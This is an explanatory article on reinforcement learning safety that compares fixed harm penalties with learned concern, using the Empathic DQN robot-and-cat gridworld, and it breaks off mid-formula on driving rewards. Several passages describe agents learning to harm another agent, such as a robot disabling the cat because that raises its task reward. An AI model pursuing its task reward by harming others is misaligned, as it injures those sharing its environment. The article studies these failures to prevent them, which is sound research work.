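# Hard-coded harm penalties and learned concern for others in reinforcement learning

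## What is a harm penalty, and what is learned concern?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code gives the agent as it works, for example for cleaning a floor or winning a game. The agent may share its surroundings with people, animals or other machines, and a reward based only on its task gives it no reason to avoid harming them. Designers can address this in two broad ways. They can add a harm penalty, a fixed amount of reward that the agent loses each time it harms someone. Or they can build in learned concern, where the agent estimates how others are faring and weighs that estimate when choosing its actions.

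*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that shares a room with a cat. The room is a gridworld, a simulated floor divided into squares. The robot earns 1 point for every time step in which it stays in working order. The cat wanders at random. When the two collide, one of them is harmed.

### States, actions and values

A state is the situation at one moment, in this case the positions of the robot and the cat. An action is a move the agent can make, here a step up, down, left or right, or staying put. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the environment changes to a new state, which depends partly on chance because the cat moves too. The task reward is what the agent receives for doing its assigned job, not counting anything added for the sake of others.

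A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms count later rewards for less than earlier ones, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total is the discounted return:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 points now, and a robot that earned 1 point at every step forever would have a return of 10.

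The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. A Q-value is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Be Considerate* that an agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

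Q-learning finds these numbers from experience, without a model of how the room works. The agent keeps an estimate for each action in each state. After every step, it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards a better informed one: the reward it just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state. Over many steps, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the distant rewards they lead to. A table with an entry for every state soon becomes too big, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for each action. The network can produce estimates for states it has never met, though they aren't guaranteed to be good. Their agent trained on random samples from a memory of past steps, because consecutive steps are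 too alike to learn from well, and it made some moves at random to explore. It outperformed earlier methods on six of seven Atari games.

### Why the task reward leaves others out

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not require and its task reward does not count. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the usual starting point for the subject, Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagine a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, even if the shortcut saves it very little. The designer wrote "move the box" but meant something closer to "move the box, within the limits of common sense". Amodei, Olah and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. They also expect side effects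 to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, states this indifference as a small theorem. Suppose two worlds have the same states, moves and task reward, and differ only in which outcomes are labelled as harm to somebody else. An agent that learns from its own reward alone, and whose input does not contain the harm labels, will learn exactly the same behaviour in both, because the labels appear nowhere in what it learns from. Balogh also reversed every label in a simulated world, and the agent's course of learning was identical. That agent could observe that the other party was thirsty, but its objective did not depend on this. The theorem shows that some signal that depends on what happens to the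 other has to reach the agent, such as a harm penalty or an estimate of the other's welfare. As Balogh points out, it does not show that concern can never arise from richer training.

The situation in the cat's room is worse than indifference, because a reward for staying operative indirectly rewards the robot for getting rid of the cat. Only the cat can put the robot out of action, and a harmed cat leaves the room.

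Ordinary products have side effects too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a case in Florida where a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces, kept cleaning and smeared the mess around the house. It also gives the example of a self-driving car that drives through puddles at speed and soaks pedestrians, which is optimal if only travel time counts. According to the paper, side effects that don't stop the agent from finishing its task are typically the ones that are hard to identify at design time.

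Because task scores alone will not reveal the problem, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each test environment both a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers wanted. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box stands in the way, and the shorter route pushes it into a corner, from which nobody can get it out. The visible reward does not change when this happens, but the hidden score drops by 10. The two standard agents tested in the paper learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score in the environments where the two scores differ. A remedy for side effects also has to leave the agent able to do the task, because the hidden score counts the task itself, and an agent that stands still and harms nothing can score lower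 than one that completes the task unsafely.

### The harm penalty

The penalty changes the reward and nothing else:

r' = r − c·[harm occurred]

Here r is the task reward, and the bracket equals 1 on a step in which a listed harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is c, which Bussmann and colleagues set at 100 for harming the cat. The agent learns from r' with the same algorithm as before. Because Q-learning passes rewards back to earlier moves, the agent can learn to avoid the moves that lead up to a collision as well as the collision itself. With γ = 0.9, a harm that is certain to occur three steps after a move lowers the value of that move by about 73 points.

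The formula is short because it leaves most of the work to the designer, who must first decide which events count as harm. A collision is an obvious one. Shutting the cat in a cupboard or blocking its way to its bowl is less obvious, and a penalty for collisions covers neither. An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. In Balogh's simulated world, where people ask an agent for water, the list of harms includes not only poisoned water but also failing to serve a request in time.

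A list of forbidden events also contains a judgement about whose interests matter. The designer may have thought of the cat but forgotten the neighbour's dog, or another robot. Parties can also disagree about the same event. Amodei and colleagues regard side effects as a stand-in for what people really care about, which is harm to the interests of others, and they note that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes.

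Detecting harm is easy in a simulator, where the code that moves the cat also registers the collision. A physical robot needs a sensor or a human witness, and it can be penalized only for harm that the sensor detects or the witness reports. Even a good sensor may not be enough without the designer's list. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall and still have no way to determine that the scratch is undesirable.

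Finally, c has to be in the same units as the task reward. A penalty of 100 cancels 100 steps of reward for a robot that earns 1 point a step, but only a tenth of the reward for a robot that can earn 1,000 for a single delivery. The designer of a cleaning robot has to decide how many seconds of cleaning to give up to avoid frightening a cat. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this among the difficulties of the field, because the task and its side effects may come in different units and the right trade between them depends on what the users will tolerate. Details of the training code matter too. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Under that rule, penalties of 100 and 2 have the same effect, at least on a step with no other reward.

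### Learned concern

The alternative leaves the task reward as it is and changes what the agent tries to maximise. In its simplest form the agent ranks its options by a weighted sum:

combined value = β·(own value) + (1 − β)·(estimated value for the other)

β is the selfishness weight. At β = 0 only the other's value counts, and at β = 1 only the agent's own value counts, which reduces the method to ordinary reinforcement learning. Bussmann and colleagues' Empathic DQN has this form.

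Suppose the robot can drive straight through the cat's corner, which is worth 10 to itself and 0 to the cat, or go round, which is worth 9 to itself and 8 to the cat. At β = 1 it drives through, by 10 to 9. At β = 0.5 it goes round, by 8.5 to 5. It goes round whenever β is below 8/9, so with these invented numbers even a robot that puts most of the weight on its own value avoids the corner. No one has to specify that driving through the corner is a harm, because the harm appears as a drop in the cat's estimated value, provided that the estimate is reasonably accurate.

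*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which is working out how another is doing, and motivational empathy, which is caring how they are doing. In the formula, cognitive empathy supplies the estimate and motivational empathy is the weight 1 − β. According to the paper, earlier methods for several agents often skip the estimate by giving each agent the others' rewards, which are available in simulation but rarely outside it. In the paper's own method, each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes happening to the others. This approximates what the others really receive when all the agents share one reward function. Otherwise, it estimates what the agent itself would have earned in the other's place, which may be quite different. For example, a robot may earn reward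 for plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat would not (Bussmann and colleagues).

Learned concern also requires people to make design decisions, such as choosing β. Bussmann and colleagues wrote by hand the code that finds the cat and represents the robot in the cat's position. They left open which kinds of reward should carry over to which kinds of creature. Physical harm probably carries over to many kinds, unlike a taste for a particular food.

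When an agent's actions affect several others, the designer must also decide how to combine their interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a separate "caring coefficient" for itself and for each of the others, and propose several ways to use them. The agent can maximise the others' expected return, or consider only whoever is worst off. It can also lose reward for leaving others worse off than at the start and gain nothing for leaving them better off. Even then, they acknowledge, the best plan might be to do some damage and just enough good to make up for it. Their formulas specify how much the agent should care, but the agent does not learn how others fare, which is the harder half of the problem. They instead supply it with a set of possible value functions and a probability for each.

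A penalty applies only to the events on its list, whereas the plain weighted sum changes with any rise or fall in the estimate of the other's value. A robot with a low β might therefore neglect its job to make the cat comfortable. The robot will also do harm freely when that harm doesn't lower the estimate.

### Two meanings of "cautious across environments"

People who want either approach to work in more than one environment may want a method that produces a cautious agent each time it is used to train a new one in a new environment. Or they may want a single trained agent that stays cautious in environments it has not seen.

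Mnih and colleagues successfully used one recipe, with the same network design and settings, for all seven Atari games, but the agent had to practise each game to play it. Leike and colleagues also want a recipe, a method against side effects that generalises across many environments. They call writing out all the safety constraints for each environment "labor-intensive and brittle", which fairly describes the work a harm penalty requires when its designer moves from a living room to a kitchen. Learned concern could save some of this labour, though a new kind of neighbour may require new code.

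The demand on a single trained agent is different, and Leike and colleagues list it separately as robustness to differences between the training and test environments. Amodei and colleagues warn of a failure of this kind, in which habits a robot learned while cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. They suggest an experiment that comes closer to testing this robustness, in which the agent meets a new random arrangement of obstacles in each episode but keeps the same goal.

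A harm penalty used only in training does not directly affect what the robot does afterward. Once training stops, the robot acts on the Q-values in its network, and subtracting c when it meets a dog in a hallway would change nothing unless it went on learning. The same can be true of learned concern. After training, the agents of Mohamed and colleagues act only on their own observations. Whether the caution lasts then depends on how accurate the network's estimates are in unfamiliar states, which designers may not foresee. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a hazard that, according to Saisubramanian and colleagues, emerged only after the product had reached Asia. If a robot learns from scratch in each of ten rooms and avoids harming the cat in all ten, that is good evidence that the training method works. Testing whether a trained robot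 stays cautious in a new room requires putting it in an eleventh without retraining it.

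## What happened when the two were compared directly?

In the study that introduced the robot and the cat, Bussmann and colleagues trained robots in three ways: on the task reward alone, with a harm penalty, and with the learned concern of Empathic DQN. They presented the study at an AI safety workshop in 2019 and described the results as a proof of concept. Both the penalty and learned concern reduced harm to the cat compared with the task reward alone, but the experiment gives much less reason to prefer one of them to the other.

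### Two networks and an imagined swap

Empathic DQN is loosely based on the golden rule, treating others as you would like them to treat you. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of watching someone walk a tightrope. We feel afraid for them because we would be afraid up there ourselves. Similarly, a robot that has learned where it is likely to come to harm can use that knowledge to estimate where a cat is likely to come to harm, without observing the cat's rewards.

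The robot has two neural networks. Q is an ordinary DQN that estimates the robot's own return. Q_emp estimates a weighted sum of the robot's value and the cat's, and the robot uses Q_emp to choose its moves.

At each step, the robot makes the move with the highest Q_emp, or sometimes a random move, and receives its reward. The code then finds the cat and constructs the imagined swap, a version of the new state in which the robot stands where the cat is and the cat stands where the robot is. It stores the step in memory, along with the swapped state. Then it draws 32 past steps at random and calculates two targets for each:

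y = r + γ·max Q(next state)

y_emp = β·y + (1 − β)·γ·max Q(swapped next state)

The first target, y, is the ordinary Q-learning target, where max Q is the highest Q-value in the state. The code shifts Q towards y and Q_emp towards y_emp. At β = 1 the two targets are the same, and the robot is a plain DQN. The formula for y_emp includes the robot's reward on this step but no matching reward for the cat, only the cat's estimated future value.

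Neither formula contains a term for harm, but Q reflects the danger to the cat. Suppose the cat has often disabled the robot by bumping into it from the square above. Q will then be low whenever the cat is directly above the robot. If the robot is about to step into the square above the cat, the swap produces a state with the cat directly above the robot. The estimated value for the cat is therefore low, which counts against the move.

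Bussmann and colleagues write that Empathic DQN can be seen as learning to maximise an estimate of the two agents' combined rewards, but it is a fairly loose approximation of that. Both halves of the target for Q_emp come from Q, which is calculated as if the robot will do whatever is best for itself from the next step onwards. Empathic DQN therefore weighs the cat's interests at every step but does not plan to keep doing so. The robot's own value for sparing the cat at one step includes the option of harming it a moment later. If the same opportunity will soon return, sparing the cat seems to lose the robot little, because it only briefly delays the reward.

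The estimate for the cat is also likely to be too high when the cat is in danger. It uses the highest Q-value in the swapped state, which is what the cat's position would be worth to a robot that was good at dodging. The cat moves at random, so a square with one way out might be almost safe for the robot but quite dangerous for the cat.

### One choice, with invented numbers

An example with invented values shows how β and c affect a single decision. Suppose γ is 0.99, the robot earns 1 point for the current step whatever it does, and it can either spare the cat or harm it. If it spares the cat, the next state is worth 50 to the robot, and the swapped state is also worth 50. If it harms the cat, the next state is worth 80 to the robot, because the room is now safe, but the swapped state is worth only 5.

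For sparing the cat, the target is

β·(1 + 0.99·50) + (1 − β)·0.99·50 = 49.5 + β

and for harming it,

β·(1 + 0.99·80) + (1 − β)·0.99·5 = 4.95 + 75.25·β

The two are equal at β = 0.6. Below that the robot spares the cat, and above it the robot harms the cat.

| | Robot's own value (β = 1) | Target at β = 0.75 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the cat | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Harm the cat | 80.2 | 61.4 | 42.6 |

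A plain DQN with the same values uses only the β = 1 column, so it harms the cat, because harming has a value of 80.2 and sparing has a value of 50.5. To prevent this, the designer has to subtract a penalty larger than the difference of 29.7. At exactly 29.7, the break-even penalty for this choice, the two actions have equal value. This calculation holds the later values fixed, but in real training they would change too, because a penalty also lowers the value of any state from which the robot would go on to harm the cat.

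If the robot would only frighten the cat, the swapped state is worth 40 instead of 5. With everything else the same, the robot leaves the cat alone only if β is below 0.25. With β = 0.5, it would frighten the cat but not injure it. The break-even penalty is still 29.7, because the robot's own gain has not changed. A robot with a penalty of 100 for both events would avoid them equally unless the designer wrote a separate penalty for each. Learned concern lets the robot treat serious and minor harms differently without separate instructions, as long as its estimates for the cat differ between the two.

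If the designer multiplies the whole task reward by ten, every value in the example rises tenfold. The break-even penalty rises to 297, but the threshold for β stays at 0.6, because the robot's value and the cat's estimated value come from the same network and grow together. This convenience of the swap does not extend to every form of learned concern, since a method that infers the cat's rewards separately has to put them on the robot's scale.

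The value of 5 in the example fills a gap in the published algorithm. A harmed cat leaves the room, and the paper does not define a swapped state for a room without a cat. Zero would be a natural choice, since the robot's own future value is zero once it is out of action. If the code instead put the robot in the cat's last position in an otherwise empty room, Q would be high because nothing there could hurt the robot. Harming the cat would then appear to benefit the cat.

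### The robot and the cat

Bussmann and colleagues call the cat's room the coexistence environment. The robot sees a five-by-five square of cells centred on itself. The network receives this view as a list of numbers, with 1 for the robot, −1 for the cat and 0 for the floor. An episode ends when the cat disables the robot or after 500 steps, so the robot can earn at most about 500 points of task reward.

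When the robot and the cat collide, the one that was above or to the right just before the collision harms the other. Bussmann and colleagues call this physics "somewhat-arbitrary", but it matters a good deal for Empathic DQN because it applies equally to both. Everything the robot learns about its own injuries is therefore also true of the cat's.

The robot receives no negative reward for being out of action, but it stops earning reward. A robot that could have continued for hundreds of steps therefore loses a lot of reward, and the swap projects that loss onto the cat.

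A standard DQN received the harm penalty of 100. The robots moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell steadily to 1% over the first million steps. Each reported curve averages five training runs.

The robots harmed the cat less often when they were less selfish (lower β), and the penalty also reduced harm. The more selfish robots survived longer and learned faster. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to the cat leaving once it is harmed. A robot that gets rid of the cat at step 40 can collect its point at each of the remaining 460 steps without risk, whereas a robot that spares the cat has to keep out of its way until the end. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat, but it took them longer.

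Survival is the robot's whole task here, so the difference shows that caring about the cat made the robot worse at its task, at least during training. Anyone who judged the robots by their task reward would have picked the ones that harmed the cat. The penalized robot faces the same trade-off, since it too stays in danger if it leaves the cat alone.

The paper plots the penalized robot's survival and harm alongside those of the empathic robots, but the written results compare only the different values of β and don't rank the penalty against Empathic DQN on either measure. They support the conclusion that each method reduced harm relative to a plain DQN.

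### The robot and the batteries

The second gridworld, the sharing environment, contains a robot, a human and nine batteries. The human moves at random. The first battery the robot collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The same scale applies separately to the human, so a battery worth little to a robot that already has many may be worth a full point to a human with none.

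If the robot takes all nine batteries, it earns 5.4 points and the human earns nothing. If the robot takes five and the human takes four, the robot earns 4.0 and the human earns 3.4, for a total of 7.4. The side effect in this environment is therefore a missed benefit rather than an injury, and no single battery is obviously the one the robot should have left.

Bussmann and colleagues measure how fairly the two share the batteries with this formula:

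equality = 2·(the smaller of the two totals) / (the sum of the two totals)

The totals are the points each has earned so far. Equality is 1 when both have earned the same number and 0 when one has all the points. The five–four split scores about 0.92.

As β fell, the robot collected fewer batteries and left more for the human. Equality was highest at β = 0.5, which makes sense because that value gives equal weight to the robot and the human. At β = 1 the robot took many of the batteries. At β = 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human, so a low β can also produce inequality.

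The swap may also partly explain the result at 0.25. Suppose a battery is worth 0.6 to the robot and 1 to the human, and only one of them can have it. Ignoring discounting, a robot that expects the human to collect the battery will leave it at any β below 0.625. The robot estimates the human's prospects from how well a trained robot would do in the human's place, but this human wanders at random and may never find the battery. At β = 0.5, leaving it is worthwhile only if the human has at least a 60% chance of getting it.

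The hand-written baseline in this environment was a standard DQN whose reward was multiplied by the current equality. Suppose the robot has four batteries and the human has one, and the robot takes a fifth battery, worth 0.6. The totals are now 4.0 and 1.0, so equality is 0.4, and the robot receives 0.24 if the code uses the updated equality. Multiplying a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 can never make it negative, so the robot still gains from taking the last battery in the room, unless the human has none. A fixed harm penalty, by contrast, could make taking that battery a net loss.

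The baseline also uses the human's actual points, which Empathic DQN never receives. The empathic robot can see how many batteries the human has collected and estimates their value from its own experience. For these reasons, the sharing environment gives useful evidence of how β affects behaviour, but only the cat's room compares learned concern with a harm penalty.

### How fair was the comparison?

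Even in the cat's room, Bussmann and colleagues did not treat the two approaches equally. They tried Empathic DQN with several values of β but report only one size of penalty, 100, and don't say how they chose it. A smaller penalty might have prevented as much harm with less effect on learning, or it might have failed. Testing one value cannot show how sensitive the method is to the designer's choice, and this sensitivity is one of the main complaints about penalties.

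It's also hard to say whether a penalty of 100 was severe or mild, because the paper gives no discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a full 500 steps of reward are worth about 99 points at the start, so a robot that was certain to harm the cat could never earn enough to offset the penalty. With γ = 0.999, those steps are worth about 394 points. A robot that expected the cat to disable it soon could then earn more by harming the cat first and accepting the penalty.

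The designer helped each robot in a different way. The penalized robot received a signal every time it harmed the cat. The empathic robot received no such signal and had to learn from its own injuries, but it had the hand-written code for the swap.

That code used the cat's true position even when the robot couldn't see the cat. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this "requires omniscience" and leave a more realistic version to future work. In the cat's room, the advantage is smaller than it sounds. If the cat is too far away for the robot to see, swapping their positions leaves them just as far apart, so the swapped view shows no other agent. In the sharing environment, the swap provides more information because it includes batteries near the human that the robot can't see. In both environments, the swapped states are used only in training. A trained robot chooses its moves by applying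 Q_emp to its own view, so it would not need to be omniscient.

The cat's room was a favourable test for both methods. The penalty covered collisions, which were the only way to harm the cat, so the test did not involve the main problem learned concern is meant to solve, that designers forget things. The room also suited Empathic DQN, because the cat and the robot were harmed under the same rule. If the robot had been too sturdy for any cat to damage, it would never have learned that collisions were dangerous, and the swap would have rated the cat's position as safe, while the penalty would have worked as before.

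The swap might also have missed a harm that the penalty missed. For example, the robot that shuts the cat in a cupboard is rewarded only for staying in working order, and a cupboard is a safe place for a robot. If it had learned this, the swap would have counted the cat's confinement as an improvement. To test how the methods handle forgotten harms, an experiment would need to include at least one harm missing from the penalty's list, preferably one that the robot and the cat experience differently.

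Bussmann and colleagues also did not test how the trained robots behaved in a new room, with an animal that moved differently from the cat, or under a changed reward. The published curves show the robots' performance during training, in the training environment. The study therefore can't show whether a robot that learned from its own injuries would stay careful longer than one that learned from a penalty.

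Bussmann and colleagues suggest further work, some of which would bring the two approaches closer together. They propose that the other agent could signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the robot can learn where its empathy goes wrong. This would give the empathic robot some of the information that a harm penalty relies on, but from the agent that was harmed instead of the designer's list. They also suggest projecting only negative rewards onto others, following the "silver rule" of not doing to others what you would not want done to you. The robot would then try to avoid injuring the cat but would have no reason to help it, much like a robot with a penalty.

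They also point out that the swap may produce situations the robot has never been in, where Q is unreliable. They suggest rewarding the robot for visiting states that resemble the other agent's, so that it gains some experience of them. This might help the robot learn about a cat's corner of the room, but it still wouldn't learn what hunger is like from going there.

### Later studies

Few later studies appear to have repeated the comparison. Researchers studying learned concern have mostly compared new methods with selfish agents or other forms of learned concern. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that Empathic DQN assumes the other agent has the same value function as the robot, and so the same goals. Their agent instead uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what another agent values from its behavior. It also varies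 its selfishness weight with the situation.

Senadeera and colleagues ran one of their tests in a version of the video game Pac-Man. The learning agent, Pac-Man, earns points for eating pellets and can temporarily gain the power to harm a ghost for another 50 points. They compared their agent with a fully selfish one, a fully altruistic one, and agents that used a constant weight, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do. Their agent harmed the ghost less and won more often than the selfish agent. They suspect it won more often because always avoiding the ghost is simpler to learn than avoiding it at some times and chasing it at others. In the cat's room, by contrast, less selfish robots did worse at their task.

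Some of the constant weights also combined a high win rate with little harm to the ghost, but others did not, and Senadeera and colleagues note that the right one is difficult to choose in advance. This suggests that β can need as much tuning as c. None of their baselines had a harm penalty, although subtracting points whenever Pac-Man harmed the ghost would have been easy. The penalty would have had to exceed 50 to outweigh the bonus, probably by some margin, since a harmed ghost goes back to its starting point and leaves Pac-Man alone for a while.

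In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues return to the assumption that others resemble the agent, but allow their goals to be analogous rather than identical. For example, one agent may be attracted to green balls just as another is to red ones. This would address the objection about identical goals.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Empathic DQN and a plain DQN as baselines, neither of which had a hand-set penalty for harm. They tested the agents in gridworlds where someone may be trapped in a vat, and Empathic DQN did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

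Work on penalties has tended to use other comparisons too. *RLVP* (2026) compares a language model trained with a harm penalty to one trained only on whether it completed the task, and reports that the penalized model took roughly one sixth as many harmful actions. Balogh compares a fixed penalty with a veto, a rule that removes harmful actions from the agent's options, by calculating when an agent would still choose harm.

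## How large must a harm penalty be?

Whether Bussmann and colleagues' penalty of 100 was large enough depends on how much the robot could gain by harming the cat. An agent that always finds the best policy will avoid the harm if the penalty outweighs the gain. Real agents learn less perfectly, but they need at least as large a penalty, because with a smaller one, better training will make them more likely to do harm.

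### The break-even condition

Suppose the agent can either harm someone or spare them. Each choice leads to some expected return from the task reward alone. Call the difference G, the amount the agent gains by harming. If a sensor or a witness registers the harm with probability p, harming costs the agent p·c on average, and it will spare the other if

p·c > G

The break-even penalty is G/p. In the earlier example with invented values, p was 1 and G was 29.7. If the sensor missed half of all harms, the break-even penalty would rise to 59.4. Delaying the penalty also raises the break-even value, because the agent discounts later losses. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the decision has to be about 11% larger.

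The break-even penalty for a harm equals the reward the robot gains by causing it, however serious the harm is. A robot that gains 3 points by running over a cat needs a penalty just above 3, while one that gains 500 by frightening the cat away needs a penalty above 500. A designer who considers only how bad each harm is may therefore set the penalty for frightening the cat far too low.

### How far ahead the robot looks

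The cat study's discount factor is unknown, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose the robot has a 1% risk of injury at each step while the cat is present and could otherwise run forever, earning its usual 1 point a step.

Without the cat, the robot's life is worth 1/(1 − γ). With the cat, the robot earns its point at each step and then has a 99% chance of continuing, so its value is V = 1 + 0.99·γ·V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99·γ). G is the difference between these two values.

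| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life without the cat | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of life with the cat | 50 | 91 |
| Break-even penalty, every harm registered | 50 | 909 |
| Break-even penalty, task reward doubled | 99.5 | 1,818 |
| Break-even penalty, half of harms registered | 99.5 | 1,818 |
| Break-even penalty, both changes | 199 | 3,636 |

A penalty of 100 is about twice as large as needed at γ = 0.99, but only about a ninth as large as needed at γ = 0.999. Raising γ this much makes a safe room worth ten times as much to the robot. The value of life with the cat rises much less, because the robot's expected survival there is only about 100 steps whatever γ is. If a designer made this change to improve the robot's planning, the same penalty would stop working.

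Doubling the task reward has the same effect on the break-even penalty as halving p. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 is still half a point above break-even after either change, but it falls below break-even after both. Neither change has to look like a safety decision. A manager might double the reward to speed up learning, and a new piece of furniture might halve p by blocking the sensor's view.

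A time limit weakens the incentive to harm the cat. If each episode ended after 500 steps, as in the cat study, G at γ = 0.999 would start at about 303 and fall below 100 when roughly 200 steps remained. With a penalty of 100, a robot that could observe the time remaining would therefore harm the cat early in an episode but not near the end.

### Penalties for the worst case

A designer who does not know G can still calculate an upper bound for it. If the task reward always lies between r_min and r_max, no choice can change the return by more than (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). A penalty greater than this bound divided by p will deter an immediate harm. For the robot, which earns either 1 or 0, the bound is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Even if the cat were certain to injure the robot, G would rise only to 99 at γ = 0.99, so a penalty of 100 would still deter the robot from harming it.

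Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a bound that also covers harm the agent can no longer prevent. They give the example of a car going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. The car has not yet hit anyone, but no action will now prevent the collision. If at most H steps pass between this point and the harm, the agent can collect up to r_max on each of them before it pays anything. Thomas and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser will choose safe actions if

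C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Their C is subtracted from the agent's reward at every step after the harm, forever, so it is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that single penalty is about 10.6 for H = 10 and about 173 for H = 100. The first figure is low because the agent also stops earning task reward after the harm. In the cat's room, however, harming the cat lets the robot keep earning reward, so the designer could not use this bound there.

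Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates C during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. This removes one source of error, because the penalty grows if someone doubles the task reward. But the highest reward seen so far may still be lower than the highest available.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for deterministic environments. If the task reward is bounded, some finite penalty, and every larger one, makes the agent avoid failure wherever it can while still doing its task as well as that restriction allows. The reward must be bounded because no fixed penalty c is enough if the reward for harm can grow without limit. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate, because it depends on the discount factor, the rewards and how the environment behaves.

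The larger the penalty c is, the less risk of harm the agent will accept. Most useful actions in the real world carry some risk, so a delivery robot that loses a billion points for bumping into a pedestrian may score highest by never leaving the depot. An enormous penalty would not have this drawback for a perfect optimiser in a world without chance.

### Calculating a sufficient weight

When the designer knows exactly how the environment works, a program can calculate the weight instead. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call this "ethical embedding". They start with separate reward functions for the agent's task, for breaking moral rules (always zero or negative) and for praiseworthy acts (always zero or positive). The agent then learns from a single combined reward:

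combined reward = task reward + w·(penalties + bonuses)

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on the penalties or on the bonuses. The designer wants the ethical policy that does the task best. They prove that if an ethical policy exists, some finite weight w makes every optimal policy one of this kind. An unethical policy may earn more task reward, but it scores worse on the ethical part, so a large enough w makes it worse overall. Setting w high enough to do this for the unethical policy that requires the largest weight rules out all the others too.

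Their algorithm finds such a w in three steps:

1. It finds all the policies that are optimal for at least one positive value of w.
2. It picks out the ethical ones by comparing their penalties and bonuses.
3. It solves a set of inequalities to find how large w must be for these policies to beat the others in every state.

The first step takes most of the computing time, but it spares the designer from training an agent again and again with different weights.

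They demonstrate the algorithm on the Public Civility Game, in which an agent finds garbage blocking its way. The agent earns 20 points at its goal and loses 1 point at every other step. Throwing the garbage at another agent carries a penalty of 10, and pushing it into a bin earns a bonus of 10. Depending on w, the optimal policy is to throw the garbage at the other agent, worth 4.67 in task reward; to get past without hitting anyone, worth 2.27; or to use the bin, worth 0.59.

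The agent therefore gains 2.4 points of task reward by throwing the garbage at the other agent instead of getting past harmlessly. It stops doing so once w exceeds 0.24, because the listed penalty of 10, multiplied by w, is then larger than 2.4. This is the break-even condition with p = 1. A larger w is needed for the agent to use the bin. The detour loses another 1.68 points, and the bonus is worth only 2.4 at the start of the game before weighting, so w has to exceed 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. An agent trained by Q-learning with a suitable weight learned to take the garbage to the bin.

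The guarantee depends on the rules the designer wrote down, and the calculation needs to cover every state the agent might reach. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the same algorithm to a simulated moral dilemma with one reward function for pushing people and another for rescuing them. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, and 3.56 when the calculation covered the whole state space. An agent with the lower weight would behave well from the usual starting point, but from some other states its best policy would be unethical.

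*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same theorem but has a single function for ethical behaviour instead of separate penalties and bonuses, so it is closer to a plain harm penalty. Calculating the weight exactly is practical only in small environments, so *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses deep reinforcement learning to approximate it for several agents that learn at once. The reliability of the approximate weight depends on the policies the program compared to find it.

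### What driving rewards imply about crashes

Ethical embedding would be a poor way to set the crash penalty for a self-driving car. An ethical policy in this sense keeps harm as low as possible, and the surest way for a car to avoid collisions is to stay parked. People who want the car to drive have to accept some risk of a crash, and the size of the penalty c determines how much.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out this level of risk from rewards that other researchers had published. They compared three outcomes: completing the drive, crashing halfway, and leaving the car parked. Then they looked for the share of successful drives, s, at which the reward makes driving and staying parked equally good:

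value of parking = s·(value of a completed drive) + (1 − s)·(value of a crash)

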